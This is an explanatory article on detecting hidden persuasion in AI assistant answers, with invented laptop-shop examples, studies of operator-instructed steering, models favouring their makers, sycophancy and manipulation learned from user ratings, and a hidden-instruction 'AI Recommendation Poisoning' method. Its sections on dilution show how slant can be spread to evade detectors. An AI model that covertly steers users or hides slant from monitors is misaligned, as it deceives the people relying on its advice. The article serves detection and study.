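# Detecting Hidden Persuasion in Otherwise Helpful AI Answers

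## What is a steered answer, and who might want one?

Hidden persuasion in AI answers is influence that the reader isn't told about. An assistant built on a large language model (a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text) can answer a question accurately and usefully while moving the reader towards a purchase, vote or belief that someone else has chosen. This matters more as people ask chatbots what they used to ask search engines, shops and friends, and as chatbots start to carry advertising. Advertising scholars, philosophers and computer scientists all study it under different names. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) uses the term "hidden intentions" for covert agendas in a model's output that can change what users believe and do.

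Take a small purchase. A student asks an assistant which laptop to buy for about $500. It is for writing, browsing and video calls, and it has to last through a four-year degree. Below are two replies of 72 words each, about two invented machines. Nobody but the student has a stake in this one:

> Either of two laptops would do for writing, browsing and video calls. The Aldern 14 costs $449, has 16 GB of memory and runs about nine hours on a charge, but its screen is rather dim. The Corvo Slim costs $499, lasts about twelve hours and weighs 400 grams less, but it has 8 GB of memory and you can't add more. Since it has to last you four years, I recommend the Aldern.

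The other comes from a shop's assistant with a standing instruction to sell the Corvo:

> Either laptop would do for writing, browsing and video calls. The Corvo Slim costs $499, which is within your budget. It is a pleasure to carry because it weighs 400 grams less than its rival, and it has a crisp, bright screen and lasts about twelve hours on a charge. The Aldern 14 costs $449 and runs about nine hours, but its screen is dim. Since you will carry it to lectures, I recommend the Corvo.

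Both replies get every fact right. They differ in four places.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What is included | The memory of both machines, and the fact that the Corvo's is fixed | Nothing about memory |
| Order | Aldern, then Corvo | Corvo, then Aldern |
| Adjectives | "rather dim" | "a pleasure to carry", "crisp, bright", "dim" |
| Closing recommendation | The Aldern, because it has to last four years | The Corvo, because the student will carry it |

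Leaving out the memory figure harms the student most. A laptop with 8 GB of memory that can't be expanded is a poor choice for four years, and a student who never sees the figure has no reason to ask about it. The last sentence then replaces the student's condition with one that suits the Corvo. But the honest reply also leaves out a fact, the Corvo's brighter screen. Every short answer has to omit something, so an omission alone doesn't prove that an answer was steered.

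The sale of the Corvo is an agenda, meaning an outcome that someone wants from the reader and that the answer serves without disclosure. A steered answer is shaped by an agenda, and a clean answer is written without one. The four differences in the table together produce slant, a systematic lean towards one side through selection, emphasis, order or wording. Slant can exist even where every statement is true. Most of the shop's reply is still sound advice. Surrounding a small amount of steering with accurate, useful material is called dilution.

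In a cruder example from *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) wrote prompts that made ChatGPT slip a "refreshing Pepsi" into otherwise ordinary advice on feeling better. This imitates a native advertisement, which is paid content made to look like the editorial or informational text around it. A banner under the reply would be separate from the advice. In another of Erickson's examples, the reply suggests a brand of antidepressant, a suggestion that might even help the reader. But the reader gets no disclosure, which is a label or notice that content is paid for or serves an interest. The operator is often the party best placed to omit one. An operator is the business that deploys a model in its product and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the user does not see.

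A detector is any automated method for checking whether an answer is steered. Many detectors are LLM judges, which are language models used to classify or score another model's answers. Suppose a detector checks 100 steered answers and 100 clean ones, and flags 80 of the steered and 10 of the clean. Its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are steered, is 80 out of 90, or about 89%. Precision is this high partly because half the answers in the test were steered. Prevalence, the share of all answers that are steered, is probably far lower in ordinary use, and precision falls as prevalence falls. For detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no, researchers report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random steered answer scores above a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. An investigator who can question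 the model directly can also use the paired-question test, which asks two questions that differ in one respect and compares how the model treats them.

### Three tests of manipulation

Whether the shop's reply amounts to manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and researchers do not agree on that.

Many definitions of manipulation require a hidden goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, and contrasts it with openly advocating a position that the listener can judge on its merits. In 2023, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a related definition, under which a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The "as if" avoids the question of whether a language model has intentions. Tarsney (2024),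 in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, doubts that it helps much, since a system's behaviour may fit no coherent set of incentives and still push people in a consistent direction. Tarsney also drops the requirement of secrecy, to which there are good counterexamples. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The agent is manipulating the buyers even if they know exactly what the agent is doing.

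Under the departure test, an answer is steered if the advice differs from what the model would otherwise have given, whether or not the steering is secret. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this test into a procedure in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave a model the same choice between two options 20 times, with no instruction to favour either. If at least 12 answers clearly picked an option, and at least 80% of those picked the same one, they recorded that option as the model's neutral recommendation. They then wrote the other option into the system prompt as the operator's goal and measured how much the advice changed. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering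 how tight things are right now".

This test depends on its baseline, and an assistant that already favours a brand can promote it without departing from its usual answers. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) compared three assistants on 207 questions and found that in at least half the topics, all three kept their favourite brand or other entity in their top five recommendations more than 80% of the time. The wording of the question made little difference. Tarsney would therefore compare the answer with the reader's considered choice instead of the model's habits. On this view, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move people away from what they would endorse after seeing all the relevant public information and having enough time to think. The shop's laptop reply is manipulative by that standard, assuming that a student who knew about the memory would buy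 the Aldern.

Another criterion is the effect on the reader's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and regards persuasion by reasons and evidence as more benign. Jiang and colleagues use a narrower test that annotators can apply sentence by sentence. A reply exploits a customer if at least one sentence turns a situation the customer has disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble, into a reason or pressure to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs does not count. Klenk considers the general idea of manipulation as bypassing reason too broad, because people can accept a trusted source's word without conscious deliberation and without being manipulated, and also too narrow, because peer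 pressure and charm can manipulate without bypassing reason. Some definitions combine the criteria. *CogManip* (2026), for example, requires covert influence that interferes with deliberation and serves the manipulator's predefined goals.

These tests can disagree about the same reply. Suppose the shop in the laptop example instead wants to sell the Aldern, and its system prompt tells the assistant to do so. The assistant would have recommended the Aldern anyway, so the student receives the clean reply, word for word. This is manipulation under the hidden-goal test, because an undisclosed commercial objective lies behind the advice, but not under the departure test, because the instruction did not change the reply. The reply also doesn't bypass the student's reasoning, since it gives the relevant facts about both machines, including those that favour the Corvo. It is not a steered answer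 under the definitions above either, because the shop's agenda did not shape it. No detector that reads only the text could distinguish the two situations, since the text is the same.

Klenk reaches a similar conclusion. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and the words alone are not enough to tell which. Klenk proposes asking why someone chose a particular means of influence. The influence is manipulative if the aim was to have an effect and the choice is not explained by any aim of revealing reasons to the other person. This can be true even of an automated system that has no intentions. The account is attractive, but applying it requires knowing how the answer came about.

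Persuasion is not suspect in general. The student asked which laptop to buy, and a reply that refused to recommend one would be worse than either of those above. Klenk points out that better health habits and effective public policy both depend on influence that works. Jiang and colleagues distinguish ordinary sales talk, which argues from the merits of the options, from replies that exploit a weakness the user has disclosed. A customer on a shop's website may expect the shop's assistant to favour the shop. *The Hidden Puppet Master* addresses whether influence is manipulation before whether it is wrong, because some steering benefits the user or the public, though it may be paternalistic. Tarsney accepts that people tolerate advertisers who put their product in the best light, but thinks AI should meet a stricter standard. People know roughly how far to discount a salesman's claims, and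 humans are similar enough in intelligence that mild deception does limited harm. Both assumptions may fail for a system that talks to millions of people at once. This is a reason to be cautious about undisclosed agendas, but it doesn't show that any particular recommendation is bad advice.

### Four sources of an agenda

The model's provider, the company that trains it, has the most direct means of shaping its answers. In July 2025 xAI changed the system prompt of its Grok 4 model after criticism of its answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company admitted that when someone asked the model what it "thought", it would infer that it should align with xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, and search for Musk's posts. This tilted its answers towards the provider, though by xAI's account nobody had ordered it. An earlier change to Grok's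 system prompt came closer to an instruction. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by xAI's head of engineering that the change had made Grok refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Finke and Casper also tested statistically for provider loyalty. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each reply was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favourably than the other companies. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid steering the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis and omission, so a company's stated policy doesn't guarantee that its models will be impartial.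 Finke and Casper leave open whether the four companies intended the result, produced it by accident, or trained models that developed such goals themselves.

Operators have a clear opportunity to steer answers. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites that run third-party chatbot plugins, and in their experiments a single sentence in the system prompt got 14 of 15 models to promote the operator's option. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, never promoted it in more than 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that promoted it rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with one. The companies and customers in these experiments were fictional, and there is less documented evidence from real deployments. Srivastav and colleagues cite a 2023 report of mental-health support apps whose operators had prompted them to promote drug sales without telling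 users that this was advertising.

A third party can also plant the agenda without the provider or operator knowing. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and Sherwood News' *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors* describes firms that flood their own websites with blog posts written for chatbots to collect and repeat. The posts need almost no human readers. Some of the firms reportedly agree to place each other well in their rankings. Microsoft (2026) found a more direct method, which its security researchers call AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its page, and the button's link contains a hidden instruction intended to be saved in the assistant's memory, for example to recommend that company first. The aim is to influence later conversations unrelated to the page. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31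 companies in 14 industries, though this count doesn't measure how often the prompts change an answer.

Training can make a model's answers lean in a direction nobody asked for. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which a safety-trained model was trained further to earn a thumbs-up from users. Its scores rose, but in rare cases it also became more manipulative towards particular users, including one whose stored profile mentioned an addiction. GPT-4o had a milder form of the problem. OpenAI withdrew a version that had become so eager to agree with people that it endorsed hugging a cactus, as Srivastav and colleagues recount.

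Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a subtler effect in a question an investor might ask. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and varied which AI company the user mentioned possibly investing in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that this had influenced its estimate. The GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues infer from such patterns that the models' own values shaped the answers, but acknowledge that this is uncertain.

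"Agenda" is a loose term for cases like these, since there may be no person who wanted the outcome, only a system that behaves as if someone did. These cases are also hard to distinguish from provider loyalty in practice, because a model that favours its maker could have learned to do so by design or by accident. The difference matters to anyone tracing the cause, since an operator's instruction is in a system prompt that somebody could produce on request, while a habit acquired in training has no written instruction to find.

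## Why do filters for harm, falsehood and poor quality let it through?

Many AI products already screen answers automatically, mostly for harmful content, false statements or poor quality. A steered answer can pass all three checks even when each filter works as intended. The shop's laptop reply, for example, is accurate and well written, and it contains nothing that most people would call dangerous.

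### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier labels text as safe or unsafe according to a fixed list of hazards. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) is a small language model that labels a user's request and an assistant's response separately, and can also name the hazard category. The categories come from *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which divides them into two groups.

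| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Core | Hate; suicide and self-harm; guns and illegal weapons; privacy; criminal planning; controlled substances; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; violence; threats; harassment; profanity |
| Fine-grained | Illegal activity; immoral or unethical content; unauthorised advice; political content, misinformation and conspiracy; fraud and deception; copyright and plagiarism; high-risk government decisions; malware; manipulation |

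"Manipulation" is the category that comes closest to describing the laptop reply. It is one of nine categories, all with few examples, that Ghosh and colleagues created from the notes annotators wrote when nothing on the core list fitted. Their best classifier received only the category names, without definitions, so it had no guidance on whether a shop's biased recommendation counts as manipulation. Annotators were told to label a text "Safe" if it was not toxic, which suggests that such a recommendation doesn't count and makes "Safe" the correct label for the laptop reply.

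Meta's moderation model, Llama Guard, has a similar gap. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories, including "Elections". The definition of that category, as quoted in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), covers only factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, so an accurate answer that favours one candidate falls outside it. The "Specialized Advice" category is too broad to help. It covers any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so it would apply to an answer about antidepressants whether or not it promotes a brand.

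High scores on moderation benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a filter can detect steering. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems from 17 developers. The five best at screening responses caught between 94% and 96% of the harmful ones. The benchmark has a "Harmful Manipulation" category, which covers scams, fraud, phishing, psychological manipulation and misinformation. But Waibl and colleagues used only requests that were unambiguously harmful or benign. They also didn't check whether the harmful responses were factually correct, because they saw a filter's job as classifying intent and type of content.

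Some newer filters are more flexible. NVIDIA's model has a mode that lets a developer write a custom policy, which could in principle forbid undisclosed promotion. But the model would still receive only the request and the response, not the shop's instructions to its assistant or a clean reply for comparison. The operator, who is the party with the agenda in the laptop example, also writes the policy.

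### Claim-by-claim fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers usually use a language model to break a long answer into small claims. They look up evidence for each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is the fraction of its claims that are supported. *TriQua* (2026) describes this "decompose-then-verify" approach as the dominant one. FActScore, from 2023, is a widely used example.

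The checker splits the shop's reply into claims such as "the Corvo Slim costs $499" and "the Aldern 14 runs about nine hours". All of them are true, so the reply scores 100%, the same as the clean reply. The missing memory figure doesn't lower the score, because the checker takes its list of claims from the answer itself. Some versions extract only claims that evidence can prove or disprove, so they may not check words like "a pleasure to carry".

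*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how little this kind of score responds to important changes. The researchers had a language model answer 6,733 questions, then had a model make two altered copies of each answer. One copy left out the most important piece of information, and the other made it false. For example, when the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the normal answer said Apache, one altered copy left out the sentence naming the tribe, and the other said Sioux. Leaving out the key fact barely changed the FActScore, and making it false lowered the score by only about 5–7%.

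A false claim can get through because the score gives every claim the same weight. The unaltered answers averaged 22 claims for questions with a single right answer and 29 for open-ended ones. One false claim among 22 lowers the score by about 4.5 percentage points, even if it is the only claim the reader asked about. Wanner and colleagues propose giving more weight to vital claims, and other methods check whether vital information is present, but someone first has to decide what is vital to the particular reader.

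That decision is hard to automate. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to turn a statement into a checkable claim. The size of the claims also matters. According to *TriQua*, small claims let a checker locate an error precisely, while larger ones preserve context that the checker may need. In the laptop reply, no single claim about the Corvo includes the context that the student needs the machine to last four years.

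*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that an advertisement inside a seemingly neutral answer can guide the user towards a product while "not being inaccurate". It cites a user's report that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, in a conversation about sushi. This anecdote doesn't establish that anyone had paid for the recommendation. But if someone had, a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong as long as the programme existed and the link worked.

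### How true statements can support a false conclusion

Readers combine an answer's statements with assumptions that the answer may never state. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou et al., 2024) makes those assumptions explicit for health misinformation that cites real studies. In one example, a study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus inhibits the repair of damaged DNA, and the false claim was that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. To get from the finding to the claim, a reader must falsely assume that the spike protein produced after vaccination behaves like the one from the virus. The finding itself is accurate, so a fact-checker that checks only the finding will miss the false assumption.

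The laptop reply has the same structure. It says that the Corvo is lighter, lasts longer on a charge and fits the budget, and it relies on the unstated premise that the student needs to consider nothing else. That premise is false, but a reader who doesn't know about the memory can't tell that from the reply.

Glockner and colleagues built their dataset by reconstructing 184 misleading arguments, with 435 gaps in reasoning in total, from articles by Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. The most common gap was the "fallacy of exclusion", or leaving out relevant evidence. They then gave language models the false claim, the accurate premise and the relevant context from the study, and asked them to identify the unstated premise and the type of fallacy.

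GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was acceptable for 32% of the gaps, compared with 13% for random guessing. It correctly identified at least one fallacy in 57% of the arguments. When the researchers supplied the hidden premise, GPT-4 named the fallacy correctly 74–77% of the time, so finding the missing step was much harder than classifying it. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models reason far better. The task was also easier than a filter's. The researchers supplied the context that exposed each gap, and every claim in the dataset was false, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find fallacies in sound arguments.

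*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested fact-checkers on misleading texts made from true statements. To make the texts, a language model split each of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events, an algorithm shuffled the events, and the model retold them as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent, his relationship with Amy ends, and Amy later goes out with John. In the altered version, Amy goes out with John first, so she appears to have provoked the violence.

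FActScore had an AUROC of 50.45% at telling the correct summaries from the altered ones, which is no better than guessing. It checks each event separately and so ignores their order, and using a stronger language model in the same procedure would not fix this. Language models that compared the whole summary with the source did better, but the best of them, GPT-4o mini, reached only 64.23%. That model was small even at the time, and today's models would probably score higher. The altered summaries are in one respect easier to catch than the laptop reply, because they imply a false order of events that a careful judge can check against the source. A selective answer need not imply anything false about the products.

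### Accurate stories about vaccines

Misleading but accurate content can do more damage than outright falsehood if many more people see it. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) compared the two for COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. It defined a story's impact by both how much the story persuades each viewer and how many people see it.

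The researchers ran experiments with a total of 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They could not test every story this way, so they used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links. They then combined these predictions with the number of Facebook users who had seen each link.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged stories that encouraged scepticism, but relatively few people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the unflagged stories had 46 times the total impact. One *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that health officials were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it. It had over six times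 as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre.

The best predictor of a story's effect on intentions was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health, according to VaccineNation's summary of the research. The *Tribune* story didn't state that the vaccine had killed the doctor, but readers could supply that premise themselves, as they could with the spike protein. They could also assume that one death was evidence of their own risk, although such deaths are very rare.

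The estimates are limited partly because the experiments measured people's intentions, which don't always lead to action. Most of the effects are model predictions that assume people scrolling through Facebook respond roughly as participants in an experiment do. Allen and colleagues calculated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if users had not seen the sceptical content, but that analysis was exploratory. Some unflagged content may also be inaccurate, since fact-checkers review only a fraction of what people post.

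The factor of 46 comes almost entirely from exposure, so it doesn't show that true statements mislead people more effectively than lies. The *Tribune* story is evidence about slant and its effects, and there is no reason to think the paper had an agenda. The ratio applies to one topic on one platform, but it does show that removing falsehoods can leave most of the persuasive material in place, which is a serious problem for an AI provider whose main safeguard is a fact-checker.

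### Quality and preference models

Developers often judge the quality of answers with a preference model, also called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they like better, and the developers train a model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Suppose the clean laptop reply scores 2.0 and the shop's reply scores 1.9. The predicted share of people who prefer the clean one is then 52.5%, barely more than half. If the developer rejects answers that score below 1.0, both pass easily.

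The two replies would probably get similar scores because they share nearly everything that people reward. Both answer the question, stay near the budget, give reasons and end with a clear recommendation. Someone who saw them side by side might notice that only one mentions memory. But when a developer compares several answers from the same steered assistant, all of them may leave out memory, and the preference model will give the best-written one the highest score.

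A preference model can even encourage steering. In Carroll's experiment, thumbs-up ratings could reward manipulation because they measured only whether the user was pleased at that moment. The student may be delighted with the shop's reply and discover the problem two years later, after ratings are no longer being collected.

Advertising can also leave the rest of an answer intact. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) created test material by instructing a language model to insert a short, subtle promotion into an existing response and return the rest unchanged. The response keeps what made it useful, and inserted advertisements tend to lower benchmark scores only slightly. A quality filter strict enough to reject the answer for that small loss would also reject many clean answers that are slightly clumsy or incomplete.

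### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how slanted it seems. An answer has 20 sentences. One is a sales pitch and scores 0.9, and the other 19 are ordinary advice and score 0.1 each. The average is

(0.9 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.14.

A clean answer would average 0.10. The gap of 0.04 would be enough if clean answers always scored 0.10, but real scores vary. Suppose the averages for clean and slanted answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.05. The AUROC is then about 71%, and a detector with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers would catch only about 6% of the slanted ones.

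Longer answers make this worse. One slanted sentence raises the average by 0.8 divided by the number of sentences, so in a 40-sentence answer the average falls to 0.12. An operator could therefore make a sales pitch harder to detect by having the assistant surround it with more good advice. Spammers created the same problem for spam filters by padding their messages with ordinary words.

The obvious remedy is to use the highest sentence score instead of the average. The sales pitch then stands out at 0.9, however much good advice surrounds it. But every extra sentence is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean sentences and its errors are independent, the share of clean 20-sentence answers with at least one flag is

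1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To wrongly flag only 1% of clean answers, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per sentence, or one sentence in 2,000. This assumes that errors are independent across sentences, but a product name that confuses the detector in one sentence may well confuse it in the next, which would concentrate the errors in fewer answers. With a 1% rate per sentence, this clustering could reduce the share of clean answers wrongly flagged from 18%, but never below 1%.

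A stricter threshold also misses more real cases. Suppose that slanted sentences score on average three standard deviations above clean ones and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The detector catches 75% of the slanted sentences at a false-positive rate of 1% per sentence, but 39% at a rate of 0.05%.

It also takes a lot of data to show that a detector's false-positive rate is that low. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, a harm filter called Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300 benign responses. A common rule of thumb is that zero errors in n cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean sentences with no false alarms.

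Using the highest sentence score helps only if the slant is concentrated. An operator could spread the same total slant over the whole answer, so that each of the 20 sentences scores 0.14 instead of 0.10.

| 20-sentence answer | Average score | Highest sentence score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One slanted sentence | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Slant spread evenly | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The average score is as weak a signal as before, and the highest score no longer helps either. Because scores vary so much, any threshold low enough to catch a sentence scoring 0.14 would also flag a great many clean sentences.

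The laptop reply is closer to this last case than to the sales pitch. Its order, adjectives and closing reason would each be normal in honest advice, and a detector that scores individual sentences can't flag the omitted memory figure because there is no sentence to score.

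## What did research on disguised advertising find about noticing and labelling?

Publishers sold native advertisements long before chatbots existed, and studies have found that most readers don't recognise them as advertisements. Labels improve recognition, but it remains uncommon.

### The persuasion knowledge model

Much of this research starts from the persuasion knowledge model, published by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people have learned about how others try to influence them and how to respond. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) explains that, according to the model, people have to recognise an attempt to persuade them before they can respond in a way that serves their own goals. A reader who never suspects that an answer is steered therefore has no reason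 to become wary, even if they are sceptical of advertising in general.

A reader who becomes wary may still accept the message. A student who learns that a shop wrote the laptop reply might ignore the adjectives, look up the missing specifications or buy the Corvo anyway. But "Since you will carry it to lectures" now sounds like a sales technique instead of advice from a friend. Friestad and Wright called this shift a change of meaning.

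People gain persuasion knowledge through experience, so someone who easily spots a television commercial can miss advertising in an unfamiliar format. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, distinguish recognising that something is advertising from understanding that its purpose is to sell or to change opinions. A label can help people recognise advertising without helping them understand its purpose.

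### How many readers recognise a native advertisement?

Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, ran two experiments with online news articles. In the first, 242 people read a page with two stories, one of which was an advertisement quoting an executive of a fictitious company. The researchers made 12 versions of the advertisement, combining four label wordings with three label positions. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Readers were seven times more likely to identify it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used vaguer terms such as "brand voice" or "presented by".

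The second experiment tracked readers' eye movements. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Yet only 17% of all readers identified the article as advertising. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 63% of readers looked at a label, so most of those who did still didn't identify the article as advertising.

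Amazeen and Wojdynski tested advertising labels on a representative sample of 800 US adults in early 2017. Most of them read a real Bank of America advertisement, a 515-word article about how Americans use smartphones for banking, on a page from Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. The researchers varied the label's wording, its prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. The less prominent label was in small, light grey type on white, and the more prominent one was in larger type on a red box.

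Overall, 9% recognised the article as advertising.

| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Low | 5.5% |
| | High | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The logo's effect was marginally significant. Younger and better-educated readers did better, which fits the idea that people learn to recognise a format through experience.

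These figures are low partly because the measure was demanding. Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked readers whether the page contained any advertising, then asked those who said yes where it was and why they thought so. Only people who mentioned the article or the whole page counted as having recognised the advertising. Some readers may have understood that the article was an ad but assumed the question was about banners.

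Asking people directly whether content is paid gives a higher figure. Hyman and Franklyn's *Going Native*, a different paper with the same main title, tested 16 native advertisements alongside ordinary advertisements and unpaid articles. On average, 37% of respondents thought the native advertisements were paid content, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Being asked probably makes people more suspicious than they are in everyday reading, so 37% may be too high, just as 9% may be too low. Even so, most people missed the advertisement under either method.

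A publisher has a reason to prefer a weak label. Readers who recognised the Bank of America advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 for those who didn't. The researchers couldn't randomly assign who recognised the advertisement, so people who already distrusted the publisher may have been more likely to recognise it. But they cite evidence that publishers had made labels less noticeable after advertisers complained that they stood out too much.

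Clear labelling may also benefit advertisers. In an experiment with 600 US internet users, *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (2022) found that the label "advertisement" made the sponsorship seem more transparent than "brand voice" did, and that this transparency improved readers' opinion of the advertisement.

### What a label changes

Eisend and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers on disclosure, covering product placements, blogs and games as well as news articles. They included only studies that compared a disclosure with no disclosure. This excluded *Going Native*, which compared different labels with each other.

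Each effect is a correlation, where 0 means the label made no difference and a negative number means it reduced the outcome.

| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | Yes |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 | Yes |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.13 | Yes |
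| Attitude towards the brand | −0.11 | Yes |
| Attitude towards the message | −0.06 | No |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 | No |

If half of a group of readers get a label, and half of the whole group recognise the advertisement, a correlation of 0.26 means that 63% of those with a label recognise the advertisement, compared with 37% of those without. The same calculation for intention to buy gives 49% of those with a label intending to buy, compared with 51% of those without.

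Labels therefore inform people much more than they change what people plan to do, which is disappointing for anyone who relies on disclosure to protect buyers. The existing evidence doesn't show that labels usually affect behaviour, but a particularly good label still could, because the average hides variation between studies and intentions can differ from purchases.

Labels that included the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.42 with recognition, compared with 0.20 for other labels. The correlation was only 0.02 for children and adolescents, compared with 0.30 for adults, although the estimate for minors is based on just 10 results. It was 0.40 in samples where everyone was aware of the disclosure, and 0.21 in the rest. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, an earlier review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, similarly concluded that few people notice disclosures,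 but those who do become more alert to persuasion.

Disclosures shown after the content made the message much less credible (a correlation of −0.42), while disclosures at other times had almost no effect on credibility. Readers may feel deceived when they learn about the sponsor only at the end. Late disclosure might therefore protect them better than an early label they ignore, but it comes after the content has had a chance to persuade them.

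Eisend and colleagues also examined how labels produce these effects. Recognising content as advertising was associated with better memory of the brand but not with a lower opinion of it. Understanding that the content was meant to persuade was associated with a lower opinion of the brand and had no clear link to memory. A small "ad" tag could therefore help the advertiser by making the brand easier to remember. This analysis combines correlations from different studies, so it doesn't prove that one step causes the next.

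Individual experiments don't always find that labels help people recognise advertising. Mule (2020), in *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure and Advertising Recognition*, tracked the eyes of 87 students in Cape Town and found no significant difference in recognition between those who saw a label and those who didn't. With so few participants in several groups, the study could easily have missed an effect of the average size. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, had more success with inoculation, or preparing people for a kind of persuasion before they meet it.

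### When disclosure backfires

A label that nobody notices has no effect, but disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who had a reason to push their clients' estimates too high. When the advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more. The clients expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated how much, so disclosure left them worse off.

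Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Disclosure can act as a moral licence, because an adviser who has warned the client feels less obliged to be fair. It also gives advisers a strategic incentive to exaggerate, to compensate if they expect the client to discount their advice.

*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice but also increase the pressure they felt to follow it. Once they knew what the adviser stood to gain, refusing could feel like denying the adviser a favour.

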